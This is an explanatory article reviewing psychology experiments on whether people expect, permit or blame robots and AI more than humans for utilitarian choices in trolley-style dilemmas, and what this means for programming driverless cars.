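# Utilitarian choices by robots and what they mean for the moral decisions of driverless cars

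## Moral dilemmas, robots and driverless cars: the background

A driverless car drives itself with no human ready to take over. The most common kind on public roads is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Like any other car, a robotaxi can get into a position where every path open to it may hurt somebody. For example, it may be unable to brake in time, and steering away from one person may take it towards another or drive its own passengers into a wall. A human driver would react in a moment, mostly without thinking, but a driverless car follows software that people wrote, trained and tested long before. So somebody at the company or in government decides in advance how the car divides unavoidable harm between its passengers and the people outside it, meaning pedestrians, cyclists and the occupants of other vehicles.

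Some of the evidence that might guide policy on driverless cars comes from psychology. In experiments, people often expect a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person to save several. If the public expects the same of driverless cars, a company that programs its cars otherwise may face anger after a crash. But an expectation can also be based on films or a vague idea of how machines work, and then it is a poor guide to what a car should do. Those who set or judge the policy have to decide how much weight to give the expectation.

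Waymo, a sister company of Google, already provides more than half a million driverless rides a week on city streets, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, although it paused its freeway rides in November 2026 after several cars drove into a closed construction zone. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes, regardless of fault, than it estimates average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same cities. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, gives a similar figure of 81% for about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Sataua reports a caution from Bryan Reimer of MIT that Waymo keeps changing its software, so results from older miles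 may reflect a somewhat different car. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, its cars have still been in roughly 180 crashes that hurt someone. The figures do not show in how many of these crashes the software had any choice about whom to endanger.

### How a driverless car chooses a path

The driving software runs through the same few steps many times a second:

1. It senses. Cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser light) give it a picture of the road and of everyone on it.
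2. It predicts where each of those people and vehicles is likely to go in the next few seconds.
3. It generates a set of paths that the car could physically follow, each with its own steering and speed.
4. It scores every path for such things as the danger of a collision, the traffic rules, the comfort of the ride and progress towards the destination.
5. It picks the path with the best score, drives the first small piece of it, and begins again.

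The motion planner compares the possible paths and picks one, using a formula called the cost function to score them. Some newer systems train a single neural network to do several of these steps together. Their priorities come from training, and there may be no formula to read.

A driverless car can favour some people over others without being programmed to choose whom to kill. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) gives an example that involves no emergency, in which a driverless car travels with a cyclist on its left and a truck on its right. The car's position in the lane shifts some safety between the cyclist, its own passengers and the truck driver, so any setting favours someone. If the car's scoring gives equal weight to each metre of clearance from the cyclist and from the truck, the car keeps to the middle of the gap. Even equal weighting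 leaves the cyclist facing most of the danger, because a collision would hurt the cyclist far more than anyone inside a vehicle. If an engineer gives more weight to clearance from cyclists, the car moves towards the truck, and its passengers take on some of the danger.

The planner also scores paths in an emergency. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, describe a car whose sensors cannot detect a pedestrian behind a parked truck until the pedestrian steps out. Braking will probably not save the pedestrian, and neither will swerving right, since the car would bounce off the parked vehicles. The car could swerve left into open space, but oncoming cars may not stop in time, and that crash could be worse. The planner has perhaps a second to compare these paths, using priorities that somebody set in advance with no particular pedestrian in mind.

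### The trolley and the footbridge

Philosophers were debating such choices well before anyone built a driverless car. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and anyone on the track the tram takes will die. Foot assumed we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one workman. Foot compared this with a case in which rioters hold five hostages and will kill them unless a judge produces a culprit for some crime. The judge could satisfy the rioters by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This would also save five people at the expense of one, yet the idea appals most people.

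Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, reworked the tram case into the two cases that psychologists have used ever since. In the trolley case, a bystander sees a runaway trolley heading for five workers and can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path. Thomson thought it permissible to throw the switch. Everyone she asked about the footbridge case said it was not permissible to push the man.

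One explanation is the principle of double effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* presents it, an agent may sometimes cause a harm that is only a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. Foot illustrates the difference by supposing that the man on the tram track survives by finding a foothold in the tunnel wall. The driver would welcome this and would not then kill him with a crowbar, whereas the judge needs his man dead. Thomson's test is easier to apply: could the agent still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted? The agent could do so at the switch but not on the footbridge, where only the heavy man's body can stop the trolley.

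Neither Foot nor Thomson thought that this settled the matter. Foot came to distinguish a strong duty to avoid injuring people from a weaker duty to help them. The tram driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should do "the least injury he can", whereas the judge would be injuring one man in order to help others. Thomson challenged the means explanation with a new case, the loop, in which the side track curves back towards the five and only the body of the one man on it will stop the trolley before it reaches them. He is a means to saving them, like the man on the footbridge, but Thomson still thought that the bystander may throw the switch, since an extra bit of track can hardly make a major moral difference. On Thomson's account, this is permissible because the bystander turns an existing threat on fewer people without violating anyone's rights along the way, whereas shoving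 a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he lands unhurt.

Scheutz and Malle tested a dilemma close to the loop on 199 people, with either a human repairman or a repair robot at the switch of a mine railway. A train without brakes is carrying four miners towards a wall. If it is sent down a side rail, it will hit and kill a lone miner, and the impact will slow it enough for the four to survive. Among participants who read that the agent diverted the train, 36% called the agent's choice morally wrong, compared with 16% of those who read that the agent let it run on. Most people therefore accepted the killing even though it was a means of saving the four, which is nearer to Thomson's verdict on the loop than to the usual reaction to the footbridge. Participants judged the robot and the human much the same, whereas a 2015 experiment that treated the lone miner's death as a side effect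 had found a difference between them. The distinction between means and side effects may not explain why the results differed, because the new story also emphasized the lives saved more, as Scheutz and Malle point out, and with about fifty people reading each version, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Most road dilemmas resemble the switch far more than the footbridge. A car that swerves away from three pedestrians and towards a cyclist does not need to hit the cyclist to save them, and the swerve would go better if the cyclist were not there. An exception would be a car that deliberately rams another vehicle to stop itself. A driverless car is also in the position of Foot's driver, not Thomson's bystander, because the car itself will do the killing, whereas the robot in the mine just happened to be near a switch. Thomson remarks that the trolley company has made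 its driver responsible for his passengers and for anyone else the trolley might harm. The driver does not have to rank those two responsibilities, since his passengers are in no danger, but a car that can spare a pedestrian only by hitting a wall does.

### Utilitarian and deontological choices

A sacrificial dilemma is an imagined case, like these, in which the only way to save several people is an act that kills another. Researchers name the two options after traditions in ethics. The utilitarian choice leaves the fewest people dead or hurt, even if it means harming someone who would otherwise be safe. Throwing the switch is the standard example. The deontological choice keeps to a rule or duty, such as not killing, even if more people die. An example is a surgeon refusing to kill a healthy patient whose organs would save five others.

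The labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" describe choices here, and a person can make a utilitarian choice without being a utilitarian. Frances Kamm (2024) describes nonconsequentialists, a broad group that includes deontologists, as people who deny that it is always right to bring about the greater good. They can still hold that consequences matter. Foot defends steering towards the one by appeal to duties and Thomson by appeal to rights, but researchers running an experiment would classify both answers as utilitarian. Similarly, someone who wants a car to swerve towards one person and away from three may not believe that numbers decide such cases in general.

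### Three things that "expect" can mean

A parent who says "I expect you'll be late" is making a forecast, but one who says "I expect you home by ten" is setting a rule, and the child will be in trouble for breaking it. Studies of robots deal with both kinds of expectation, which are easy to confuse.

A prediction is what people think a robot will do. A norm is what they think it may or ought to do, and researchers measure it by asking whether an act is permissible, wrong or required. Blame is how much fault people assign to the robot once they know what it did. Someone might predict that a robot will throw the switch because she thinks machines choose whatever saves the most people, yet believe that no machine should be allowed to do so. If the robot does throw it, she might blame the robot very little and its manufacturer a lot.

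Moral norms distinguish what is permitted from what is required. Everyone Thomson asked agreed that the trolley driver may turn the trolley, but only some thought he must. Thomson also suspected that the bystander who throws the switch wrongs the man who dies, even though the act is permissible. Asking survey participants only whether an act is acceptable will miss these distinctions. Blame also needs a separate question. Scheutz and Malle asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the act was wrong and then for a blame rating from 0 to 100, partly because the philosopher Byron Williston had argued that a person in a dilemma can act wrongly without deserving blame.

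A human–robot asymmetry is a difference in how people judge a human and a robot that make the same choice in the same situation. Reviewing the classic dilemmas, Bonnefon and colleagues report that people blame a human more for sacrificing one person than for letting several die, and that this pattern disappears or even reverses when a machine decides. This finding about blame does not by itself establish what people predicted the machine would do, or which choice they would have approved beforehand.

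Predictions, blame and norms have different uses for someone writing a policy. Predictions matter because people act on them. A pedestrian who is sure that the car will swerve, for example, may step out less carefully. Blame gives some indication of how the public will react after a crash. Only norms directly concern what the car should do, and even they need not be decisive. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest looking at how far experts agree as well as how far the public does. Where experts agree and the public is split, the policy should probably follow the experts and explain why. Where experts are reasonably divided, a public consensus might decide the matter, provided that it holds up across different ways of asking and does not just reflect majority prejudice. The decision is harder when the public firmly opposes a united body of experts. Bonnefon and colleagues allow that bias may then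 be driving the public view, but they want psychologists to show that it is.

Bonnefon and colleagues also give a practical reason for asking the public. Driverless cars can save lives only if people use them, and people who are outraged by how the cars treat passengers or pedestrians may refuse to. The researchers argue that cyclists and pedestrians should have a say as well as customers, because the cars put them at risk.

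## How to measure what people expect of a robot

In 2015 the psychologist Bertram Malle, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and three colleagues published the first comparison of how people judge a human and a robot in the same sacrificial dilemma. They concluded from two online experiments, with 316 people in all, that people expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one person for the good of many. That conclusion depends on choices that any researcher, or any transport ministry running its own survey, has to make: which dilemma to use, how to describe the agent, what to ask, whether each person judges one agent or both, and how to analyse the answers.

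### The dilemma and the agent

The 2015 story is an earlier version of the mine-railway dilemma that Scheutz and Malle used. A repairman, or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", can save four miners by diverting their runaway train onto a side rail, where it will kill a lone miner. In this version the train slows down because the side rail is long, so the lone miner's death does nothing to save the four. The human and robot versions differ only in the agent, so any difference in the answers too large to be chance must come from the agent.

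The choice of dilemma limits how large a difference a study can find between judgments of robots and humans. Most people accept diverting the train whoever does it, so approval of the robot cannot be much higher than approval of the human. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, therefore used a harder case in the second of their two experiments. The agent can stop the train by opening a chute that drops a cart onto the track, but a miner working behind the cart will fall through with it and die. After exclusions, the sample was 712 Japanese students and 422 American crowdworkers (people who fill in online surveys for small payments). Overall, 45% of the Japanese and 56% of the Americans said opening the chute was permissible. In Japan, 51% would permit the robot to do it and 40% the human, but the agent made no real difference in the United States, where the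 figures were 55% for the robot and 57% for the human.

*Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas* (Chu and Liu, 2023) covers both the trolley and footbridge dilemmas. Participants said what humans and robots should do in one study, and morally judged what each had done in another. In the trolley case, they wanted much the same utilitarian choice from both agents. In the footbridge case, more of them thought that a robot should act than thought that a human should. The choice of dilemma can therefore change whether people appear to hold robots and humans to the same norm. Since most road dilemmas resemble the trolley case, its result is more relevant to driverless cars.

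The description of the agent needs the same care, because a survey about "an AI" is a poor substitute for one about "a robot". *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) compared a human with a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot and "an advanced state-of-the-art Artificial Intelligence" that had no body and watched the mine through cameras. Participants distributed blame to the AI much as they did to the human, and only the mechanical-looking robot drew a different pattern of blame. Malle and Scheutz could not readily explain the AI result, but they suspected that most people have no clear picture of what "an AI" is and fall back on what would be right or wrong in general.

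Small changes in wording can affect the results too. Half of the participants in the first 2016 experiment read that the agent had to decide whether to switch the train "onto the side rail". The other half read about directing the train "toward the single miner", which describes the same act but mentions the victim. The human–robot asymmetry in blame appeared only with the neutral wording. Someone drafting a question about cars faces the same choice between "change lanes" and "drive towards the cyclist".

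### The question

Researchers usually ask about permissibility before participants learn what the agent did, and about wrongness and blame afterwards. The 2015 study used all three kinds of question, and some results held up better than others.

In the first experiment, 65% of participants said it was permissible for the human to divert the train, and 78% said it was permissible for the robot. The p-value was .08, which means that if people judged the two agents alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about eight times in a hundred. Researchers normally want fewer than five. When Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed the data, with 127 participants, they got 65% for the human and 74% for the robot. The p-value was .36, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

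In the second experiment the team asked whether the agent's decision was morally wrong. When the agent diverted the train, 49% of participants called the decision wrong for the human and 13% for the robot. When the agent let the train run on, the figures were 15% and 30%. So people condemned the human more often for acting and the robot more often for failing to act. This was by far the most striking result of 2015, but it has not held up. Malle and Scheutz asked about wrongness again in three experiments with 633, 941 and 423 people, and found no significant asymmetry in any of them. In the last, which used the chute, 25% called it wrong for the human to act and 20% called it wrong for him not to, compared with 18% and 24% for the mechanical robot. These differences run in the same direction as in 2015, but they are much smaller and could easily be due to chance.

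People may think a robot is permitted to make the sacrifice without thinking it must, so neither question shows what they would require. Chu and Liu's question about what the agent should do comes closer to measuring that. A regulator deciding whether to oblige all cars to make the utilitarian choice needs that kind of question, but asking whether the choice is permissible may be enough when deciding whether to let a manufacturer offer it.

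In the mine-train experiments, the team also did not ask people to predict what the robot would do. In 2015 they asked about permissibility, wrongness and blame, so when they wrote that people "expected" the robot to make the sacrifice, they meant that people thought it should.

The same people can give different answers to questions that sound alike. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes the third experiment in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu, Yu and Xu, 2023). Whether a human or an AI made a decision did not affect how moral or how wrong participants rated it. Yet they rated the AI's action as less permissible and more blameworthy than the human's in the trolley case, though not in the footbridge case.

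This is hard to reconcile with the other results. The 2015 figures leaned towards permitting the robot more than the human, and Chu and Liu found their difference in the footbridge case but not in the trolley case. Zhang and colleagues asked about an AI, which may partly explain the conflict given what Malle and Scheutz found, but that is a guess. Studies have not reliably shown that people permit a robot to make a utilitarian choice more readily than a human in switch-like cases. The Japanese results are the best evidence that they do. In the first experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, which gave 503 Japanese adults the original switch story, 65% permitted the robot to act and 55% permitted the human. But the American replications that Scheutz and Malle ran for *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* found no difference in norms.

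### People who refuse to blame a robot

Questions about blame pose a particular problem because many people think a robot cannot deserve blame. In the first 2016 experiment, 36% of those judging an artificial agent rejected it as a target of blame in their explanations, writing, for example, that it had no moral capacities or that its programmers were responsible. Only 17% rejected it as a target of a wrongness judgment. Komatsu and colleagues likewise found that more people rejected a robot as a target of blame than of permissibility judgments. They also found that a smaller share of people refused to judge the robot morally in Japan than in the United States (19% against 25% in the chute experiment).

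Many of these people set the blame scale to zero, which lowers the robot's average whatever it did. A researcher can leave them out, as Komatsu and colleagues did. But random assignment makes the people who judge the robot similar to the people who judge the human, and excluding those who won't blame a machine removes people only from the robot group, so the two groups may then differ in other ways. Reporting the result both with and without the exclusions, as Malle and Scheutz did, is safer.

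People who give a robot zero blame matter a great deal to a car company, because someone who thinks it silly to blame a machine may be furious with whoever built it. Using stories about automated driving, medicine and the military, Meier, Wylie and Laham found in *Who's to Blame?* (2025) that when people blamed one agent more they blamed the other less, whether the agents were humans or machines. A survey that measures only blame for the robot will therefore miss part of the blame, so it should include a separate scale for the company.

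Meier and colleagues also found that people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, and that it made no difference whether the agent was human or machine. This does not contradict the mine-train results, because two norms conflict in a sacrificial dilemma, so people can disagree about which decision is the violation.

### One agent or both

In the 2016 and 2021 experiments, each participant read about one agent making one decision. The alternative is to show every participant both the repairman and the robot.

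Showing each participant both agents takes fewer people, because each person serves as their own comparison. It also puts the two answers on the same scale. When separate groups rate the agents, one group may give the robot a 30 because that seems like a lot for a machine, while the other gives the repairman a 30 because that seems like little for a man who let four people die. But someone who sees both versions can tell what the researcher is interested in, and may give identical answers to be consistent or different ones because the survey seems to call for them. Separate groups are a better guide to public reaction after a real crash, because people then usually judge only the car that was involved. In a policy consultation, if a ministry wants to know whether people would, on reflection, hold cars and drivers to different rules, it makes sense to show participants both.

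The order of the questions also matters, even when each person judges only one agent. Komatsu and colleagues, following the 2015 procedure, asked whether it was permissible to divert the train, had participants write down why, and only then revealed the decision and asked about blame. Someone who has just defended diverting the train in writing may feel obliged to blame an agent that doesn't divert it. Malle and Scheutz mention that they had recently found effects of question order for both human agents and robots. If the order shifts the answers about both agents equally, the comparison between them is still valid. But if it shifts them unequally, it can create an asymmetry or hide one. The cleanest remedy is to ask each group only one question, which requires more people. If that is too expensive, researchers can randomize the order and check whether it changes the result.

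### Comparing the gaps

Participants rated blame on a sliding scale from none at all to the most possible, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. In the first 2015 experiment, participants gave the human an average of 47.7 for diverting the train and 24.7 for not diverting it. They gave the robot 41.5 for diverting it and 34.3 for not diverting it. Participants blamed the robot less than the human for acting, but people might give robots lower ratings for everything because some of them think that machines cannot deserve blame. Participants also blamed the robot more for acting than for not acting, but they did the same with the human, and this may only reflect a general dislike of causing a death.

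The way around both problems is to compute, for each agent, the gap between blame for acting and blame for not acting:

- human: 47.7 − 24.7 = 23.0
- robot: 41.5 − 34.3 = 7.2

The main finding is the 15.8-point difference between the two gaps, which statisticians call an interaction. If people took ten points off everything a robot did, both of the robot's ratings would fall but its gap would stay the same. If people disliked active killing equally in humans and robots, both gaps would grow by the same amount. One gap becomes larger than the other only if people think the choice itself should count differently for humans and robots. The subtraction does not fully correct for people who answer zero to everything, because they also pull the robot's gap towards zero, so the result is still worth checking without them.

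The same calculation works for the later experiments. The table gives average blame for acting and for not acting, with the difference in brackets. In experiments that used pictures, "Robot" means the mechanical-looking robot.

| Experiment | Human | Robot | Difference between gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, first experiment, switch | 47.7, 24.7 (23.0) | 41.5, 34.3 (7.2) | 15.8 |
| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment, switch, neutral wording | 47.9, 27.8 (20.1) | 24.0, 31.4 (−7.4) | 27.5 |
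| Malle and Scheutz, second experiment, switch | (18.1) | (13.4) | 4.7 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment, chute, text only | 53.0, 22.3 (30.7) | 26.4, 26.4 (0) | 30.7 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment, chute, with picture | 49.9, 32.2 (17.7) | 33.6, 38.7 (−5.1) | 22.8 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, first experiment, switch, Japan | 38.3, 22.0 (16.3) | 36.3, 30.4 (5.9) | 10.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, second experiment, chute, Japan and US | 41.2, 14.3 (26.9) | 42.4, 23.7 (18.7) | 8.2 |

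The gap is larger for the human than for the robot in every row, so the results agree more than those for the permissibility and wrongness questions. People blamed the robot more for doing nothing than for acting in only two of the seven rows, although many summaries present this as the general finding. In most of the other rows, people blamed the robot more for acting, but by a smaller margin than they did the human.

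The table is less clear about where the difference comes from. In the 2016 experiments, it comes mostly from acting, since people blamed the robot far less than the human for killing the one miner. In the 2021 experiments, people blamed the two almost equally for acting but blamed the robot more for doing nothing. This may be partly because the 2016 averages include people who refused to blame a robot, whose zeros lower both of the robot's ratings, while the 2021 averages leave them out. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that the robot may get more blame for inaction mainly because people understand why a person would hold back in such a hard situation, and so blame the person less.

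Komatsu and colleagues also looked separately at participants who had said it was permissible to open the chute and then learned that the agent had left it shut. These participants gave the robot just under 17 points more blame than the human, with similar results in both countries. Komatsu and colleagues assume that these participants saw the inaction as violating a norm. That doesn't follow from their answer, because someone can think it permissible to open the chute without thinking it wrong to leave it shut. The participants had also stated their view on permissibility moments earlier, so an effect of question order would be most likely to appear here.

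### How many people it takes

The differences in the last column range from about 5 to about 31 points, and four of the six found after 2015 are not statistically significant by the usual two-sided test. Malle and Scheutz called their second experiment a failure to replicate. For the text-only part of their third, they report a p-value of .031, but this matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The two-sided value is about .06. The part with pictures gave .08, and the Japanese switch experiment gave .06. Three of these four results would be significant by a one-sided test, so counting successes and failures is not a good way to read the table.

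Small samples explain much of the scatter. The first 2016 experiment had 633 participants, but Malle and Scheutz divided them among four agents, two decisions, two wordings and two ways of showing the pictures. This made 32 versions with about 20 people each, and only about 160 people, in four groups, contributed to the comparison in the table. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 30 points, so the difference between gaps has a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way. If the true difference were 15 points, experiments of this size would often produce estimates anywhere from almost nothing to 30.

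Komatsu and colleagues cite an average effect size of 0.25 standard deviations from a series of studies with more than 3,000 American participants. Here, that corresponds to a difference of about 15 points between the gaps. A researcher needs about 500 people across the two agents for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size. With 160 people, the chance is only about one in three. Permissibility questions also require large samples. Detecting a true difference between 65% and 78% takes about 185 people per agent, and detecting one between 65% and 74% takes 400 or more. The 2015 team had about 80 per agent in each experiment, if the participants were evenly divided.

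The blame results are compatible with a single modest effect, measured imprecisely. But Malle and Scheutz took part in every experiment in the table and in the later article *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), so these results do not independently confirm one another. In a first attempt in Japan in 2016, Komatsu did not find the blame pattern, although the methods differed. Zhang and colleagues found more blame for the AI in the trolley case, and a 2026 repeat of the mine-train case found no significant difference between the human and the robot.

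### Wanting a robot to act, or to save more lives

In every version of the mine story, the agent saves more people by acting, either by diverting the train or by opening the chute, so the utilitarian choice is always the active one. A participant who blames the robot for letting the train run on may want robots to minimise deaths, or may simply want them to do something in an emergency. A repair robot is there to deal with problems on the railway, and one that stands still while a train runs away may look broken. Both attitudes produce the same answers, so a larger sample would not separate them.

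Reversing the story would help test whether people want robots in particular to save the most lives or to act. Suppose the train is already heading for the lone miner, and diverting it would save him but kill four others, so doing nothing leaves the fewest people dead. If people want robots to save the most lives, they should judge a robot more harshly than a human for diverting the train. If they want robots to act, they should judge the robot more harshly for leaving the switch alone, as in the original story.

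Almost everyone will condemn killing four people to save one, whoever does it, so the reversed story leaves little room for a difference between agents. A researcher can make the choice harder by reducing the four to two and giving the agent a special duty to the lone miner, such as an assignment to keep him safe. The utilitarian choice is then to do nothing, and the deontological choice, on one view of that duty, is to act. A researcher can also use a rescue dilemma in which the agent must act.

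A survey about driverless cars can go wrong in the same way. If the three pedestrians are always in the car's lane and the one pedestrian is always beside it, researchers can't tell whether participants favour saving the most people or favour swerving. Half the participants should therefore see one person in the lane and three beside it. Engineers need to know which preference people hold, because in that second scene a car programmed to minimise casualties would stay in its lane, while a car programmed to favour evasive action would swerve into the three pedestrians.

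## Why people expect robots to make utilitarian choices

The mine-train experiments measured norms and blame, but not what participants expected the robot to do. *Artificial intelligence and moral dilemmas* (Zhang, Chen and Xu, 2022) measured these expectations in four studies with 804 people in total. In all four, participants thought an AI more likely than a human to make the utilitarian choice. The difference held for impersonal dilemmas, where something like a switch stands between the agent and the victim, and for personal ones like the footbridge case. The evidence that people expect AI to be more utilitarian is therefore stronger than the evidence for differences in norms and blame, which appear in some experiments but not others.

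Psychologists have proposed at least five explanations for these findings. Some are mainly about prediction and others about norms or blame, so evidence for one does not necessarily count against another.

| Explanation | What it mainly explains | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Robots seem cold | Prediction | The less warmth people see in an agent, the more they expect it to sacrifice someone |
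| People judge machines by outcomes and humans by intentions | Norms | Harm counts for more when a machine causes it, even by accident |
| Machines seem less able to plan and control themselves | Norms | People judge a machine more like a human once they think it has these abilities |
| People excuse humans more readily | Blame | People want the same choice from both agents but blame them differently for it |
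| Refusing to kill makes a human seem trustworthy | Norms and blame | A human gains trust by refusing, and a robot does not |

### Cold calculation

Most people feel some horror at the thought of pushing a man off a bridge. If they believe that a robot feels no such horror, they may conclude that it will simply compare the numbers. In their second study, Zhang, Chen and Xu measured how warm (roughly, friendly and well-meaning) and how competent people thought AI was, and explored whether either perception contributed to the prediction that AI would make utilitarian choices. An AI might sacrifice the one person because it does not care about him, or because it is good at working out which option saves more people.

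Psychologists usually test an idea like this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups a third factor explains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people put the chance of a sacrifice at 70% for an AI and 50% for a human, and also rate the AI as colder. The analysis compares the AI and human estimates among people who gave the agent they judged the same warmth rating. If the difference shrinks from 20 points to 5, warmth could account for the other 15, but if it stays at 20, warmth explains none of it.

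Even a large drop would not prove that coldness causes the prediction. Participants who have seen many films about ruthless machines might rate an AI as cold and also predict that it will kill, without either belief producing the other. To rule this out, researchers would have to tell some participants that an AI is warm and others that the same AI is cold. Until then, coldness is a plausible reason for the prediction, supported only by exploratory evidence. Predicting that an AI will kill also does not mean approving of it. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found that people would rather machines did not make such decisions at all.

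### Outcomes and intentions

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions to humans and machines in more than 80 randomised experiments. They concluded that people judge machines mainly by the outcomes of their actions, and humans more by their intentions. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo used a much smaller set of stories, most of them from that book. They found the same pattern in answers from 625 British adults, though the effects were smaller.

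Each participant read nine short stories about "Alice", who was either a human or a machine. In one, Alice digs through an unmarked grave with an excavator. In another, she gives women smaller pay rises than men. Participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each action was. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the wrongness rating from the other two, with every rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

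- human: wrongness = 0.161 + 0.204 × harm + 0.372 × intention + 0.226 × harm × intention
- machine: wrongness = 0.199 + 0.334 × harm + 0.216 × intention + 0.158 × harm × intention

For a pure accident that does the greatest possible harm, intention is 0 and harm is 1. The formulas give a wrongness of 0.37 for the human and 0.53 for the machine. If the agent does the same harm entirely on purpose, they give 0.96 for the human and 0.91 for the machine. So people judge the machine more harshly than the human for accidents, but judge both about equally when the harm is deliberate.

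People may want utilitarian choices from a robot because they judge robots more by outcomes and humans more by intentions. Someone who looks only at outcomes will compare four dead miners with one and conclude that the robot should divert the train. Someone who looks at intentions will notice that a repairman who throws the switch has chosen to send a train at a man, while one who stands back has not set out to kill anybody. This would explain why *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) found that people condemned the human more for acting and the robot more for doing nothing. Three later experiments did not reproduce those results, possibly because the two formulas differ least for deliberate harm, and an agent in a sacrificial dilemma knows what will happen and decides anyway. The outcome explanation is strongest for accidents, which are far more common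 on the road than dilemmas.

When people judge a robot's choice, they consider who is innocent as well as how many lives are saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on a rescue at sea. The rescuer had to save either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. Participants thought better of a robot that saved the innocent person than of one that saved the other two, and a web survey of about 19,000 people gave the same result. Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, adds that people let a human lifeguard choose either way without judging the choice more harshly.

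Someone who cares about outcomes can still reply that an innocent person's death is worse than a guilty person's. This view is reasonable, but it no longer supports the utilitarian choice as researchers define it. The rescue experiments also fit the suspicion that some people who blame the robot in the mine just want it to act. When every option involves acting, people no longer prefer saving the larger group, at least when that group is to blame for the accident.

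### Agency and the ability to feel

People may care less about a machine's intentions because they think it has hardly any. Many psychologists describe the minds that people perceive in others along two dimensions. Agency is the ability to plan, act and exercise self-control, and experience is the ability to feel things such as pain, fear or guilt. People generally see humans as having a lot of both, and machines as having moderate agency and very little experience.

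Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo tested whether these perceptions matter by changing a few words in the description of the machine. Some participants read that it had both agency and experience, some that it had only one, and some that it had neither. If either perception explains why people judge machines differently, raising it should make them judge the machine more like the human.

Raising a machine's agency brought judgments of it closer to judgments of a human. In the worst possible accident, the fitted formulas give a wrongness of 0.58 for a machine with low agency, 0.41 for one with high agency, and 0.37 for the human. Averaged over all combinations of harm and intention, the distance from the human formula falls from 0.07 to 0.03. Experience had no effect that appeared in both of the researchers' statistical models.

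It is fairly clear that people are more forgiving of accidents by a machine that seems able to plan, but much less clear that they pay more attention to what it intended. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo conclude that higher agency makes people give less weight to harm and more weight to intention. Both of their models support the claim about harm at the low levels of intention typical of these stories. For intention, they simplified the formula by dropping a term that was significant in only one of the models. With that term restored, higher agency barely changes the weight of intention at a typical level of harm in one model, and reduces it in the other.

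The agency result offers a reason for the finding about outcomes. It is also compatible with the idea that people predict utilitarian choices from robots because robots are cold. The ability to feel made no difference here, but participants were judging how wrong an action was after reading about it, not predicting what a robot would do. A person may predict that an unfeeling machine will push the man off the bridge, yet think its lack of feeling irrelevant to whether the push is wrong. None of the nine stories was a trolley or footbridge case, so nobody yet knows whether changing a robot's apparent agency would change what people want from it in a sacrificial dilemma.

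### Excuses for humans

People may hold a human and a robot to the same norm but forgive one of them more easily for breaking it. Robots get more blame than humans for inaction. Komatsu and colleagues' explanation is that people can picture themselves at the switch, unable to kill a man, but find it much harder to imagine being the robot. If this is right, the difference in blame should come mainly from inaction, and people should want the same choice from both agents.

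The evidence on inaction supports reasonably well the idea that people expect robots to make utilitarian choices. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) reviews the work that followed the 2015 study and reports that people consistently blamed a robot more than a human for doing nothing, but often blamed the two similarly for acting. The 2016 experiments fit this pattern less well, because most of the difference between robots and humans came from cases where they acted.

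Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, tested the broader idea that people accept different justifications for what humans and machines do. They used a story based on a war film. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide attack, but a child has entered the area the missile will hit. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI must decide whether to launch or cancel. About 83% of participants thought the pilot should launch, 83% thought the AI should and 80% thought the drone should, so the norms were practically the same, but blame differed. In the first study, the extra blame for cancelling rather than launching was about 14 points higher for the pilot than for the machines, and in the second it was about 19 points higher for the pilot than for the AI.

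This is the reverse of the mine case, where people judged the human less harshly for failing to act. It is also evidence against the idea that people generally want utilitarian machines. If people wanted machines above all to save the most lives, and most of them thought launching would do that, they should have been especially angry with a machine that cancelled.

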